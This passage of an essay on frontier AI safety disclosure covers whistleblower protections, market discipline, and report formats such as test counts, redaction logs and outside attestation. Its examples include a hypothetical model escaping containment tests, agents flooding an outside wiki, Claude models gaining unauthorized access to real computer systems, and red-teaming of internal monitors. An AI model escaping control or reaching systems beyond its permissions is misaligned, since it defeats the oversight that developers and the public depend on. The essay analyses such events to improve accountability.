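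Anthropic still had the transcripts, so it used one of its models, Claude Sonnet 5, to search every message people had sent during the affected period. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from exercises in which people deliberately tried to get harmful answers. Staff read the remaining 62 and a random 30 from the exercises, and found no clearly concerning misuse.

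This is fairly good evidence that nobody used the gap to plan an attack, but by the 3/*n* rule, 30 transcripts without a problem are consistent with problems in up to about 10% of the flagged exercises. The search could also only find what Claude recognized as dangerous, so it may have missed someone who disguised a question well. Anthropic acknowledged that the discovery made "other, similar issues unknown to us" more likely.

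### What employees can safely report

Employees often know about a safety problem long before anyone outside the company does. SB 53 bars frontier developers from retaliating against employees who report such a problem to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with the authority to investigate. The protection covers employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents.

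To qualify for protection from retaliation, an employee needs reasonable cause to believe that the company poses a specific and substantial danger resulting from a catastrophic risk, or that it has violated SB 53. If the employee shows that a protected report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

Large developers must also let these employees report concerns anonymously inside the company, and share the reports with officers and directors every quarter. Connecticut has enacted a similar rule. Pao and colleagues point out that investors could later use such reports to argue that a company knew its public statements about risk were false.

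The protection has several gaps. It doesn't cover reports to journalists, customers or outside evaluators such as METR. It applies only to the developer's employees, so the contractor who tested Larch's model would have to rely on other laws. Someone who reported an event like the wiki incident might not qualify, because that incident may not have involved a catastrophic danger or a violation of SB 53. An older California law protects workers more broadly, but mainly when they report suspected violations of the law. New York's act has no whistleblower section. The EU code mentions protection from retaliation only as one example of a healthy risk culture, although general EU whistleblower law may also apply.

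A dispute at OpenAI has raised questions about how freely employees can talk to outside evaluators. On October 9, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to the Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

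The three researchers dispute this account and accuse OpenAI of putting its interests before safety. According to Korbak, the company said the problem was the way of communicating with METR, but talking to METR was the job. In a letter, the three said they feared that communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

Outsiders can't judge which account is right without seeing the messages and the policies. OpenAI has a legitimate interest in controlling sensitive information, and a company that can't rely on its staff to respect agreed limits may give outside reviewers less access. But even if OpenAI's account is correct, other employees may decide it is safer to tell evaluators less.

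Suppose each person who knows a fact has a 2% chance of revealing it in a given year, independently of the others. If 200 people know it, the chance that at least one reveals it that year is 98%. If ten people know it, the chance is 18%. If fear of dismissal halves each person's chance to 1%, these figures fall to 87% and 10%. Only a few people may know the result of a particular safety test, so it could easily stay secret even at a company where employees feel fairly free to speak.

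### Facts that leave no outside trace

The wiki incident came out after agents had left thousands of posts on a site that OpenAI didn't control. An outsider also tipped off Anthropic in April 2026 about a second failure on its contractor platforms. The company confirmed that a few contractors had exploited a flaw to use models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview, one of its most capable. Anthropic stopped the access within 90 minutes of learning about it, but the flaw had been exploitable for several weeks.

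Journalists, victims and other outsiders can find events like these because they affect someone or something beyond the company. Failed tests of unreleased models, decisions to skip a test, forecasts of the next model's abilities, and weaknesses that no attacker has found usually have no such effect. Outsiders will learn about them only from the company, its staff, a reviewer with inside access, or a regulator with the power and a reason to ask.

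A reviewer can sometimes reveal that a fact exists without revealing the fact, as METR did when it listed the kinds of evidence Anthropic had removed. For its August risk report, Anthropic also used its own model, Claude Mythos 5, as a reviewer. It gave the model access to internal messages, documents and code, and asked whether the draft misrepresented, omitted or over-redacted anything. Claude objected that Anthropic had completely redacted one of the incidents most informative about its models' alignment, and argued that the company could have published a less detailed version.

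Anthropic published the criticism without describing the incident. Its own model is hardly an independent auditor, and the company decided what the model could see and what to publish. Even so, readers now know that such an incident occurred and can ask about it.

None of these routes can recover information that nobody recorded. Anthropic could check for misuse during the eleven-month gap in its filters only because it still had the contractors' transcripts. The retention rules in SB 53 and the EU code cover redacted text, incident records and similar documents, but not ordinary conversations with a model.

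## What changes after companies disclose

Even a complete and honest report reduces risk only if someone acts on it and the company then behaves differently.

### From the reader to the company

*Full Disclosure* (2007), by Archon Fung, Mary Graham and David Weil, compares disclosure laws in fields from mortgage lending to drinking water and explains how disclosure can change what companies do. Readers notice the information, understand it and change their behavior, and the company then notices that change and responds. This cycle works best when the information reaches people as they are making a decision. One of the book's main examples is Los Angeles County, which has required restaurants to post hygiene grades since 1998.

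| Step | Restaurant grade | AI system card |
|---|---|---|
| A reader notices | The letter is in the window | The result is deep in a long document that few customers open |
| The reader understands it | A is better than C | A 3% escape rate means little without details of the test |
| The reader acts | The diner walks to the next restaurant | A hospital may need months to rebuild its software around another model |
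| The company feels it | Tables are empty that evening | A few lost customers barely show in fast-growing revenue |
| The company responds | Staff clean the kitchen | Researchers may not know how to fix the problem |

The cycle works only if all five steps do. If each step worked 80% of the time, independently of the others, the cycle would work 33% of the time. At 50% per step, it would work 3% of the time. Clearer writing in a system card helps mainly with the second step, so it may achieve little on its own.

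The third step is especially weak for AI safety. A hospital that dislikes Larch's escape rate needs a safer alternative, but Larch's rivals may not have published a comparable figure. A model that only Larch's own staff use has no customers who could switch to a rival.

### Where publicity seems to have worked

The most encouraging evidence comes from US mines. Since 2010, the Dodd-Frank Act has required mining companies that file with the SEC to include in their financial reports safety records that the federal mine safety agency already published online. Christensen, Floyd and colleagues (2017) found that, after the change, safety citations fell by 11% and injuries by 13% at mines owned by SEC filers, relative to other mines. Labor productivity also fell by about 0.9%. Allmendinger and colleagues cite the fall in injuries as evidence that public disclosure can give AI companies a reason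 to reduce risk.

Christensen and colleagues think greater awareness of the records explains the effect. Some of that awareness may have been inside the companies, since an executive who has to sign a list of safety violations may act before an investor complains. But Congress passed the law three months after an explosion killed 29 miners in West Virginia, and listed companies might have reacted more strongly to that disaster than private ones even without the new rule.

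If the mine-safety result carries over to AI, moving safety findings from system cards into annual reports could matter even though the cards are already public. But AI developers have no common definitions for a model escaping or deceiving people, like those mine inspectors use to count violations and injuries. None of the 50 companies that Partnership on AI reviewed had moved safety findings into their annual reports.

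In AI, the best-known case is *Gender Shades* (2018), in which Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested commercial software that guesses a person's gender from a photograph. They used 1,270 photographs of members of parliament from three African and three European countries. The paper named the three vendors and reported that their software misclassified at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men but between 21% and 35% of darker-skinned women.

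Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test in August 2018 and added two vendors that the first audit had not covered.

| Vendor | Named in the first audit | Error on darker-skinned women, first audit | Error in August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Face++ | Yes | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | Yes | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 22.5% |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 31.4% |

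The improvement was large and fast. The first round of testing didn't include Kairos and Amazon, so the comparison can't show how much they had improved without being named. Still, it is unlikely that all three named vendors were about to fix the problem anyway.

Later work found limits to this success. In *Saving Face* (2020), Raji, Gebru and colleagues warned that an audit tends to influence only the companies, tasks and groups it covers. A US government test of 189 face recognition algorithms in 2019 found that many still wrongly matched people from some demographic groups 10 to 100 times as often as people from others. Matching faces is a different task from guessing gender, so this result supports the warning. IBM stopped selling general-purpose face recognition in 2020, and Microsoft announced in 2022 that it would retire its gender-guessing feature.

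*Gender Shades* also had advantages that most AI safety tests lack. Outsiders could buy access to the software, run the test themselves and express the result as one number per vendor. Nobody outside Larch could have repeated its containment test, because the model was unreleased. The vendors in *Gender Shades* could also fix much of the problem with better training data.

The restaurant grades were once stronger evidence than either of these cases, but later research has challenged that evidence. In 2003, Ginger Jin and Phillip Leslie compared Los Angeles with the rest of California and found that the grades had cut hospital admissions for foodborne illness by 20%. In 2019, Daniel Ho, Zoe Ashwood and Cassandra Handan-Nader used better data and found the same apparent benefit in other Southern California counties that had not changed their grading rules. The largest salmonella outbreak in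 the state's history had hit Southern California before the grades began, so illness would have fallen in Los Angeles afterwards anyway.

Restaurant grades are about as easy to notice, understand and act on as any disclosure could be. Diners may have used them to choose where to eat, but closer analysis did not support the claim that the grades made people healthier. It would be unwise to assume that a long system card works better.

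### What AI incidents do to filings and share prices

Investors who rely on securities filings seldom learn of AI incidents. In *The AI incident disclosure shadow*, Chincholikar and Chawla (2026) took 307 incidents from a public database, covering 21 US-listed companies from 2019 to 2026. For each incident, they searched the annual, quarterly and current reports the company filed in the 12 months after it.

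| Most specific disclosure found | Incidents |
|---|---|
| The incident itself | 4 (1.3%) |
| A related lawsuit, investigation or other legal consequence | 3 (1.0%) |
| General language about the same kind of technology or harm | 278 (90.6%) |
| Nothing related | 22 (7.2%) |

The general language was often only loosely related to the incident. In 84 of the 278 cases it covered both the technology and the type of harm, and in the other 194 it covered only one. To check their search, the researchers read every relevant filing for 40 of the incidents with no specific disclosure, and found none that they had missed. They do not claim that any company broke the law, since many of the incidents may have been too small to matter to investors.

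In two of the specific disclosures, companies reported large costs from changes they had already decided to make. Zillow reported charges of about $304 million for winding down a business that bought and sold homes with the help of an algorithm. General Motors reported $478 million for restructuring Cruise, its driverless-car subsidiary. None of the 70 incidents involving misinformation or other harmful content led to a specific disclosure, nor did any of the 57 involving errors by generative AI.

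All of these incidents had reached the press, so investors could have learned about them elsewhere. Jiang, Neyland and colleagues (2026), whose work Allmendinger and colleagues cite, found that share prices react less to an AI incident if the company had already disclosed the risk. This could mean that disclosure works. Suppose an incident would take $5 off a share worth $100. Investors who think it is 10% likely will pay $99.50, so the price falls by $4.50 if it happens. If a warning convinces them the chance is 40%, they will pay only $98, and the price falls by only $3 if the incident happens. The warning lowers the share price by $1.50 on the day it appears, which gives managers a reason to fix the problem before anyone gets hurt.

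But the smaller fall has other possible causes. Companies that disclose AI risks may be larger, so one incident matters less to them. Most warnings are also too general to raise anyone's estimate from 10% to 40%. If a warning reduces the later fall without causing an earlier one, it protects the company from investors' anger and weakens its reason to prevent the incident. Jiang and colleagues' result is consistent with either explanation. To tell them apart, researchers would have to check whether prices fall when a company first publishes the warning.

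Several other studies suggest that investors take some account of AI risk. Cao, Liu and colleagues studied US annual reports from 2010 to 2023 and found that companies disclosing more AI risks had more volatile share prices (*What Firms Disclose About Their Use of AI*, CLS Blue Sky Blog). Options traders also expected larger swings in these companies' shares. That may be because investors learned from the disclosures, or because companies in uncertain businesses have more to warn about.

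*Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?* (2026) uses newspaper coverage instead of company reports. It sorts 7,787 *Wall Street Journal* articles from 2016 to 2025 into four types of AI risk and tests whether shares that move with each type of news earn different returns. The results vary by type. For example, shares exposed to news about misinformation earned a premium. The category for socioeconomic and environmental harm may combine stories that push prices in opposite directions, such as job losses and energy use. Such a premium shows that investors care about a topic in the news, but not that they reward a company for being safer than its rivals.

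The pressure from a single incident is hard to estimate. *How artificial intelligence incidents affect banks and financial services firms?* (Durongkadej, Hu and Wang, 2024) found an average short-term loss of 21% after AI incidents, but that average comes from only five US companies, so one very bad case could account for much of it. The sample of cybersecurity incidents is larger. *Reassessing the market impact of cyber incidents* found no statistically significant effect on share prices across all incidents from 2012 to 2022, after allowing for volatile markets and for shares that move together. Data breaches were an exception, with an average loss of 1.3%, or $1.9 billion.

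A loss of that size justifies some spending on prevention. Larch is worth $200 billion, so a 1.3% loss is $2.6 billion. If better security would cut the yearly chance of such a breach from 10% to 5%, shareholders should be willing to spend up to $130 million a year on it. For most other kinds of incident, the evidence from cybersecurity gives shareholders little reason to spend anything on prevention.

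### When every company gives the same warning

Cybersecurity also shows how disclosure guidance can make disclosures less informative. Companies that warned about cyber risk used to be more likely to suffer a breach later, so investors could learn something from the warning. In October 2011, SEC staff published guidance on when companies should disclose these risks. The link between warnings and later breaches then weakened because companies began to include the warning regardless of their exposure, according to a 2018 study by Li, No and Wang, cited by Allmendinger and colleagues.

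An invented example shows how much information this can destroy. Suppose 5% of companies will suffer a breach next year. Before the guidance, 30% of those companies and 10% of the rest publish a warning. A company with a warning then has a 14% chance of a breach, nearly three times the average. After the guidance, those figures rise to 95% and 90%, and a company with a warning has a 5.3% chance, barely above average. Readers now learn more from silence than from a warning, because a silent company has only a 2.6% chance, but fewer than 10% of companies are silent.

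Most large US companies now warn about AI risks. Even without any guidance, these warnings seem to be becoming boilerplate, as cybersecurity warnings did after the SEC staff issued guidance in 2011. That guidance told companies to avoid boilerplate, so asking for specific language is probably not enough.

Earnings calls can stay informative when risk factors don't. Jamilov, Rey and Tahoun measured cyber risk from what people said on quarterly earnings calls at more than 14,000 companies in over 90 countries between 2003 and 2025. According to their abstract, which appears in Marginal Revolution's *The Anatomy of Cyber Risk* (2026), this measure predicts cyberattacks and affects option prices. Earnings calls are short, and analysts can ask about whatever worries them, so managers have less room for standard warnings. A similar measure for AI might reveal more than another count of risk factors.

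Required warnings can still be useful. University at Buffalo (2023) describes research on whether the risk factor disclosures that the SEC has required since 2005 make a sharp fall in a company's share price less likely. One of the researchers, Szu-Yin Wu, said the results support the agency's push for more disclosure. A lower risk of such a fall would benefit investors even if the company's products were no safer.

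### Side effects

Standard wording spreads partly because it offers legal protection. US law often shields a company's forecasts from lawsuits if the company adds meaningful warnings about what could go wrong. Lawyers have reason to include even warnings that may prove unnecessary, because each adds only a few lines of text and leaving out one that turns out to matter may lead to a lawsuit. Annual reports therefore tend to accumulate warnings, which makes the few that are specific to the company harder to find.

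Disclosure rules can also discourage testing. Polinsky and Shavell (2012), in *Mandatory versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, showed that companies may investigate their products' dangers less if they must publish whatever they find. Suppose a company, Larch, is considering a test that costs $0.5 million and has a 30% chance of a bad result. Publishing a good result would bring in $2 million of extra business, publishing a bad one would cost $10 million, and nobody penalizes Larch for silence. If Larch can withhold a bad result, it gains $0.9 million on average by testing. If it must publish either result, it loses $2.1 million on average, so it has a financial reason not to test.

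| Situation | Larch's expected gain from testing |
|---|---|
| Larch may hide a bad result | $0.9 million |
| Larch must publish any result | −$2.1 million |
| Larch must publish, but finding the fault early would save it $20 million | $3.9 million |

In the third case Larch runs the test despite the rule, because it would otherwise have to pay for the damage itself. The temptation to skip a test is therefore greatest when the damage would fall on other people. Researchers would struggle to measure how often developers skip tests for this reason, since developers can always say they were saving money. A rule that requires developers to run the test as well as disclose the result removes the temptation, but regulators can only require tests they have thought of.

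Competitors can use what a company publishes, which sometimes improves safety. If Larch explains how it closed its escape route, rivals can copy the repair, and everyone else is safer even though Larch loses an advantage. If Larch instead publishes the methods that let AI speed up its research, rivals can build dangerous systems sooner. Anthropic said it had removed this kind of information from METR's assessment. A rule that treats both repairs and research methods as trade secrets would keep useful repairs private. *AI Governance through Markets* (Tomei, Jain and Franklin, 2025) suggests audits as a compromise, because an auditor can assess the risk without exposing the technology.

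Companies now also use AI to write the disclosures. Investors traded less on risk sections with more AI-written sentences, even though the sections were easier to read. Esade suggests that investors may find it harder to spot anything new in standard prose, or that they may have learned to expect little and stopped reading closely. These sections also attracted more trading by individuals, who are more likely than professionals to take a polished document at face value.

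Companies could disclose less because their readers use AI. *Voluntary Disclosure, Misinformation, and AI Information Processing* models investors whose AI tools sometimes invent facts. Staying silent is then safer for a company, because the tool may produce something false about it anyway. Investors also discount what a company does publish, in case the tool got it wrong, so the company gains less by publishing. In the model, both effects lead companies to disclose less. More reliable tools would weaken these effects.

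### Whether markets can discipline AI risk

Tomei and colleagues argue that markets could do much of the work of governing AI if companies disclosed risks in a standard form. They have in mind insurers, auditors, large customers that set conditions for suppliers, and investors who research a company before they buy. They value an AI investment with a standard formula:

RAV = E(X) − λσ(X)

RAV is the risk-adjusted value, E(X) is the expected return, σ(X) is the standard deviation of that return, and λ is how much the investor dislikes uncertainty. Suppose a Larch product has an expected return of $100 million and a standard deviation of $200 million, and λ is 0.2. The product is worth $60 million to the investor ($100 million − 0.2 × $200 million). If credible safety tests halve the standard deviation, it is worth $80 million. Larch would gain $20 million from good evidence of safety, even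 if no regulator were involved.

Insurance offers precedents. When insurers raised premiums on commercial buildings in areas prone to natural disasters, some owners put on new roofs to get better terms. Cyber insurers charge less to companies with good security and turn away some with poor security. In both cases the insurer has a contract with the company and loses money if it misjudges the risk.

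The main objection is that E(X) counts only the investor's own gains and losses. Tomei and colleagues acknowledge this and do not claim that markets alone can protect society. In the earlier example, Larch has a 0.1% chance each year of causing a $10 trillion disaster, and its shareholders can lose at most $200 billion. Suppose a safety measure would halve that chance at a cost of $1 billion a year.

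| Who decides | Expected saving per year | Worth $1 billion? |
|---|---|---|
| Society as a whole | $5 billion | Yes |
| Larch's shareholders | $100 million | No |
| An insurer that covers Larch for up to $10 billion | $5 million | No |

Everyone in this example knows the exact risk, so better disclosure would not change the shareholders' answer. Raising the insurance limit would help, but no insurer could pay out $10 trillion.

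The best reply is that many of Larch's shareholders also own shares in other companies. Suppose a pension fund owns 1% of every listed company, and the disaster would wipe $3 trillion off the stock market. The fund's share of the yearly cost of the measure is $10 million, and its expected saving is $15 million, so it should want Larch to adopt the measure. Disclosure could matter here, because the fund can't do this calculation without an estimate of the risk. The fund would then have to persuade enough other shareholders, and it would fail wherever founders control most of the votes. Customers can also look beyond their own losses. A government that buys AI systems could refuse to buy from Larch until it adopted the measure, though Larch might choose to lose the contract instead.

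Companies have fixed AI problems after incidents, but mostly under pressure other than securities disclosure. Cruise recalled the software in all 950 of its cars after the October 2023 crash. Meta shut down Facebook's face recognition system in November 2021, eight months after a court approved a $650 million privacy settlement. Snap added safeguards to its chatbot. Allmendinger and colleagues attribute these changes to regulators, courts and the press, not to securities disclosure. They see a less direct benefit in disclosure, since managers may also start to monitor a risk that the company names in its filings.

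Regulators and courts can make shareholders pay for harm that would otherwise cost them nothing. If skipping the safety measure gave Larch a 50% chance each year of a delayed release costing it $3 billion, the expected cost would be $1.5 billion a year, and the $1 billion measure would be cheaper.

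## Reporting formats that make a gap visible

Regulators, insurers and shareholders can respond to a missing safety result only if they notice the gap. Readers are poor at noticing gaps unaided, but a document's format can make them visible. Some formats require a company to answer a fixed list of questions or count all its tests, and others record what the company removed or changed. An outside reviewer can then sign the completed document.

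### Fields that a company can't leave blank

A form with fixed fields sets the questions in advance, and the company must answer each one or state that it is withholding the answer. If system cards had a "Containment test" field, Larch would have to enter the result, "withheld" or "not tested", and a reader who had never heard of containment would learn that the subject exists. The form might also help a company that doesn't know its own result, because whoever filled it in at Larch would probably call the contractor to ask what had happened to the test.

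Stanford researchers do something similar from outside, with an index that scores developers on 100 transparency indicators. In Stanford CRFM's *xAI Transparency Report*, the entry for how xAI acquires its training data is "Not disclosed", with a score of 0. Developers' average score on the index rose from 37 in October 2023 to 58 in May 2024, according to CDT (2025), a digital rights group. In the 2025 edition, Meta's score fell from 60 to 31 and Mistral's from 55 to 18 (Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline*). Someone reading only Meta's latest documents could easily have missed this decline. The scores are comparable only to the extent that the questions stayed the same.

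Companies can game a field by filling it with a phrase such as "robust safeguards", but requiring a number makes this harder. They can also write "withheld" too often, though a count of withheld fields at the top of the page would expose that. A harder problem is that there is no field for a danger nobody has thought of. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, assessed the frameworks of 12 developers and found that most scored near zero on commitments to look for previously unknown risks. The page should therefore include a field for anything the company found that the other fields don't cover.

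A nil return is a required statement that there was nothing to report in a period. Without one, a quarter with no incident report could mean that nothing happened, that the company didn't look or that it kept quiet. Investors generally can't sue under Rule 10b-5(b) over a pure omission, but a false nil return is a false statement, so they could have a case if the incident was material and the company knew about it or was reckless.

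A company can truthfully report no incidents after a bad quarter if the definition of an incident is narrow. Anthropic reported on July 30, 2026, that its Claude models had gained unauthorized access to real computer systems in three incidents, according to a notice accompanying Anthropic's *The Need for Transparency in Frontier AI*. Under California's definitions, a developer might have no critical safety incident to report after break-ins like these if they injured nobody and the model hadn't deceived its developer. A company can also report no incidents because it didn't look for any, so it should have to state what it searched and how much of its activity the search covered.

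### Counting every test

Suppose an unsafe model has a 20% chance of passing any one safety test, and its developer runs ten independent tests but publishes only the passes. The developer has about an 89% chance (1 − 0.8^10) of getting at least one pass to publish, and about a 62% chance of getting two or more.

To see how useful the total is, suppose also that a safe model passes each test with probability 0.9 and that the reader initially gives the model a 50% chance of being safe.

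| What the reader learns | Chance that the model is safe |
|---|---|
| The developer ran one test, and the model passed | 82% |
| The developer ran ten tests and published one pass of its choice | 53% |
| The developer ran ten tests, with one pass and nine failures | Almost 0% |
| The developer ran ten tests, with nine passes and one failure | Almost 100% |

A reader who sees one pass but not the number of tests run can't tell which row applies. Real tests often overlap, which reduces the effect of selection. If all ten tests always gave the same result, an unsafe model would have only a 20% chance of producing a pass.

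A full count gives the number of tests the company started, finished and abandoned, and how many the model passed. The easiest way to game it is to redefine what counts as a test. Larch could call its first nine attempts rehearsals, adjust the grading until the model passed, and report one pass out of one. It could also add easy tests to raise the pass rate. To prevent this, the company could number every test and set its pass mark before the test starts, and file the list with an outsider. A reviewer could then compare the list with the company's computing bills to look for unregistered runs.

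### Recording what the company removed or changed

A redaction log lists each passage the company removed, with its length and subject, the reason for removing it, who has read it, and whether any public conclusion depends on it. The last item shows readers how much they are taking on trust. METR's notice about Anthropic's redactions gave some of this information.

In July 2025, Anthropic proposed a transparency law that would let companies redact trade secrets, confidential business information and anything that would materially compromise public safety or a model's security. Companies would have to identify and justify any "redactions or omissions". Including omissions is useful because a company could otherwise avoid having to justify a redaction by never writing the sensitive passage. But nobody can list everything a document leaves out, so the rule would work best alongside fixed fields.

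Companies can also cite a respectable reason, such as security, for removing embarrassing information. *A Safety-Claim Audit Framework for Frontier AI Documentation* accepts that some redactions are legitimate, but argues that readers should still be able to see where the company made a judgment and what remains inaccessible. To meet that standard, a company could write "We removed the method of escape; the 3% escape rate does not depend on it" rather than just "Removed for security."

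Tracked changes show the old wording, the new wording, the date and the reason. Stelling and colleagues found that some developers had apparently weakened their safety commitments without clear justification. Without a change log, they argue, outsiders can't easily tell a sensible revision from a weaker promise. Vague commitments make this harder still, because readers can't tell whether a risk limit has changed if it was only ever described as "acceptable". All 12 developers scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate.

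A company could hide one important change among 200 small ones, or rewrite the whole document so that readers can't compare it with the old version. It should therefore list changes to limits, tests and promises separately, and give results under both the old and new limits. If Larch raised its limit from 0 to 10 escapes in 300 runs, its model would go from failing to passing without having changed.

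### A signature from an outside reviewer

In an attestation, an outside reviewer signs a statement about what the company has published. The statement should cover what the reviewer checked, what the company refused to show, who paid for the review, and whether the public text fairly reflects the full version. This is stronger than the certificate in Anthropic's 2025 proposal, in which companies would vouch for their own compliance.

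Companies could shop around for a lenient reviewer. If each reviewer has an independent 20% chance of wrongly approving an unsafe model, a company that asks five has a 67% chance of getting at least one approval it can publish. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation proposes a partial solution in *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026). Developers would choose accredited verifiers but also receive audits assigned by the government. In the final phase, the government would assign one verifier to each area of risk.

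How audits are funded is another concern. AVERI, a nonprofit auditor, took no payment for its audit of Google DeepMind, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). It refuses money from frontier developers but accepts free use of their models. To pay for audits on a larger scale, Miles Brundage of AVERI has suggested pooled industry funding and a rule that "auditees can pay but not select".

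Transluce, another nonprofit evaluator, gives a useful declaration of its funding in its *Independence and Transparency Policy*. In 2025, 32% of its revenue came from the personal holdings of Anthropic employees and 6% from those of OpenAI employees, all as unrestricted donations. It received nothing directly from developers and had carried out no paid evaluations. These figures let readers judge for themselves whether the donations matter.

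Critics have also attacked some evaluators for their close ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement concerned with AI risk (Curi, *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, 2026). Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning their own standards body without government oversight (The Information, *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*). A signature from that body probably wouldn't count as an outside one. CDT warns in *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) that a badly designed assessment system could protect AI companies more than people.

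It is also unclear what a reviewer could certify today. Cotra points out that companies don't make structured, standardized claims about risk that anyone could cleanly verify. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* similarly objects that a policy blueprint from OpenAI relies on evaluation methods and certified assessors that don't yet exist. This is a strong objection to having a reviewer sign the statement "the model is safe", but a much weaker one to having them sign "Larch started 20 tests and the model passed 15". An auditor can check the second statement with existing methods if the company has kept proper records.

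### What the current proposals ask for

Strauss and colleagues base their proposal on the SEC's 2023 cybersecurity rule, which has two parts. Item 1.05 of the current report (Form 8-K) requires a company to report a material cyber incident within four business days of deciding that it is material. Item 106 requires the company to describe in each annual report its processes for managing cyber risk, who oversees them, and whether such risks have materially affected it. The last requirement works a little like a nil return, because a company with no problem still has to say so.

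The SEC issued staff guidance in 2011 and a Commission statement in 2018 before adopting the rule in 2023. Strauss and colleagues think the rule has made incident reports much faster and easier to compare. This is plausible, but the source they cite is the rule itself, which was written before its effects could be observed.

Social Science Research Council's *Quality over Quantity* (2025) proposes adding an item to the current report for AI incidents, such as a model mispricing loans or the sudden loss of an outside model that a product depends on. Companies would report an incident if it meaningfully affected operations, customers, compliance or financial results. A new annual section would cover how the company uses and tests AI, who is accountable, and which suppliers it relies on. Companies would label the main entries with machine-readable tags so that analysts could compare them.

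The council also wants the SEC to issue guidance first. It suggests that an unusual rise in harmful outputs or in successful attempts to bypass a model's safeguards could lead a company to consider filing a report. That would bring some safety data into the process, but Larch would still have to report its 9 escapes only if they had a material effect, for instance because the bank might cancel its contract. When Strauss and colleagues wrote in October 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI were both private, so the proposal would have covered neither. Anthropic listed on the stock market in November 2026, so the proposal would now cover it, but still not OpenAI. The researchers would also reverse the 2012 changes that made it easier for large companies to stay private. The SEC's current leadership has shown little interest in AI-specific rules.

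Partnership on AI's *AI Disclosure Recommendations* (2026), a draft published in July, suggests voluntary disclosures under the headings of governance, strategy, risk management, and metrics and targets. Some of the prompts are pointed, such as what share of revenue comes from high-risk uses of AI and what thresholds trigger board attention or public disclosure. The suggested metrics include incident reports and audit results.

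*AI Transparency Starts With the Audience* (Allison-Hope and Wallace, 2026), written by a consultant to Partnership on AI and a member of its staff, starts from what companies should publish, for whom, and for which decisions. The draft's table rates incident reports as a main source for regulators, business customers, insurers and safety researchers, but of limited use to investors. Under the draft, companies leave out anything immaterial. This keeps reports short, but a reader can't tell whether a company considered containment and judged it immaterial or never considered it. A one-line list of the subjects that the company considered and rejected would solve most of this problem.

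The most specific questions are in Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, which covers models that developers use for sensitive work such as AI research. Its table has 15 questions about capabilities, use, safeguards and governance. Four have priority:

- Which worrying behaviors does the developer monitor, and how will it respond to them?
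- How do the internal models' capabilities differ from those of public models?
- What safeguards are in place?
- What proportion of changes to the training process does a human expert review, and how?

Developers would report every 90 days, or sooner if their use of these models changed significantly. If little had changed, they could mostly reaffirm the previous case for safety, which is close to a nil return.

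Guidelight AI Standards, the group behind the May letter on xAI's "unpriced risks", works outside government and is backed by private donors, according to WIRED. A private group can issue a transparency standard without the SEC's approval, but nobody has to follow it. One way to give such a standard some force, as Guidelight's letter shows, is to tell investors about a developer's poor practices just before they decide what its shares are worth.

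| Device | Strauss and colleagues | Partnership on AI | Charnock and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed fields | Annual section with machine-readable tags | Optional headings; companies skip immaterial items | 15 questions |
| Nil return | No; a current report follows only a material incident | No | Nearly, through the 90-day report |
| Count of all tests | No | No, though audit results are a suggested metric | No, though developers describe how they stress-tested safeguards |
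| Redaction log | No | No | No, though public reports may contain redactions |
| Tracked changes | No, though tags make comparison easier | No | No, though significant changes trigger a new report |
| Outside attestation | No; relies on SEC enforcement | No, but asks who conducts audits and how often | No; suggests sharing details with outside evaluators |

The missing test count is the most serious gap. Larch could run 20 tests, describe only the five with the best results, and still follow all three proposals. This gap would also be one of the easiest to fix, since a safety team needs a list of its own tests anyway.

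### Objections and layered disclosure

In *AI Model Facts*, published by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, Perault argues that many transparency mandates do little for users and threaten to overwhelm startups. The firm has an interest in this argument because it invests in startups, but the concern is reasonable. One answer is to exempt small companies, as California does from most of its requirements. Charnock and colleagues expect most of the cost to come from setting up the first report, because large developers already have to write quarterly risk summaries for California. They did not estimate the cost, so this is a guess.

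Security is a better reason to withhold details than to withhold a whole subject. Charnock and colleagues distinguish between methods for shaping a model's behavior, which developers can usually describe safely, and the specific safeguards that catch misuse, which attackers could study. Sharing details of those safeguards with the right outsider can still improve security. For example, David Rein of METR spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and found new vulnerabilities.

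Concerns about competition are harder to address, because if a developer revealed that it had moved much of its computing power to internal research, rivals might rush to do the same. The developer could instead publish a less exact figure, wait a few months before publishing, or give the figure only to a regulator.

Requiring more text could also produce more boilerplate, as happened with cybersecurity warnings after 2011. The descriptive parts of these proposals are most vulnerable, because any company can write that its board "oversees AI risk". Fields for totals, limits and dates are harder to fill with standard prose. Like other disclosure rules, requiring only a test count could discourage testing, since Larch could improve its record by running fewer tests. A required list that visibly marks items as "not tested" would remove much of that benefit.

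Layered disclosure partly answers many of these objections. The company publishes a short summary and gives regulators and reviewers a confidential annex. Under ARI's plan, for example, developers would file confidential reports on how far they had automated their own research, and the government would publish an annual aggregate. *Transparency Guidelines for Generative AI Chatbots*, from Singapore's IMDA, includes a sample information card for ordinary users, who often find existing information too technical or too close to marketing.

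The public layer of a layered report can become more reassuring than the private one, as in Anthropic's August risk report. To limit this, the public page could list the private annex's headings, and the reviewer could sign a statement that nothing in the annex would change the public conclusions.

### A specimen disclosure

This is how Larch might have reported its containment failure on a single page. Every name, figure and date is invented.

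**Larch L-4: safety disclosure for July 1 to September 30, 2026**

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Published | October 12, 2026; replaces the version of July 10 |
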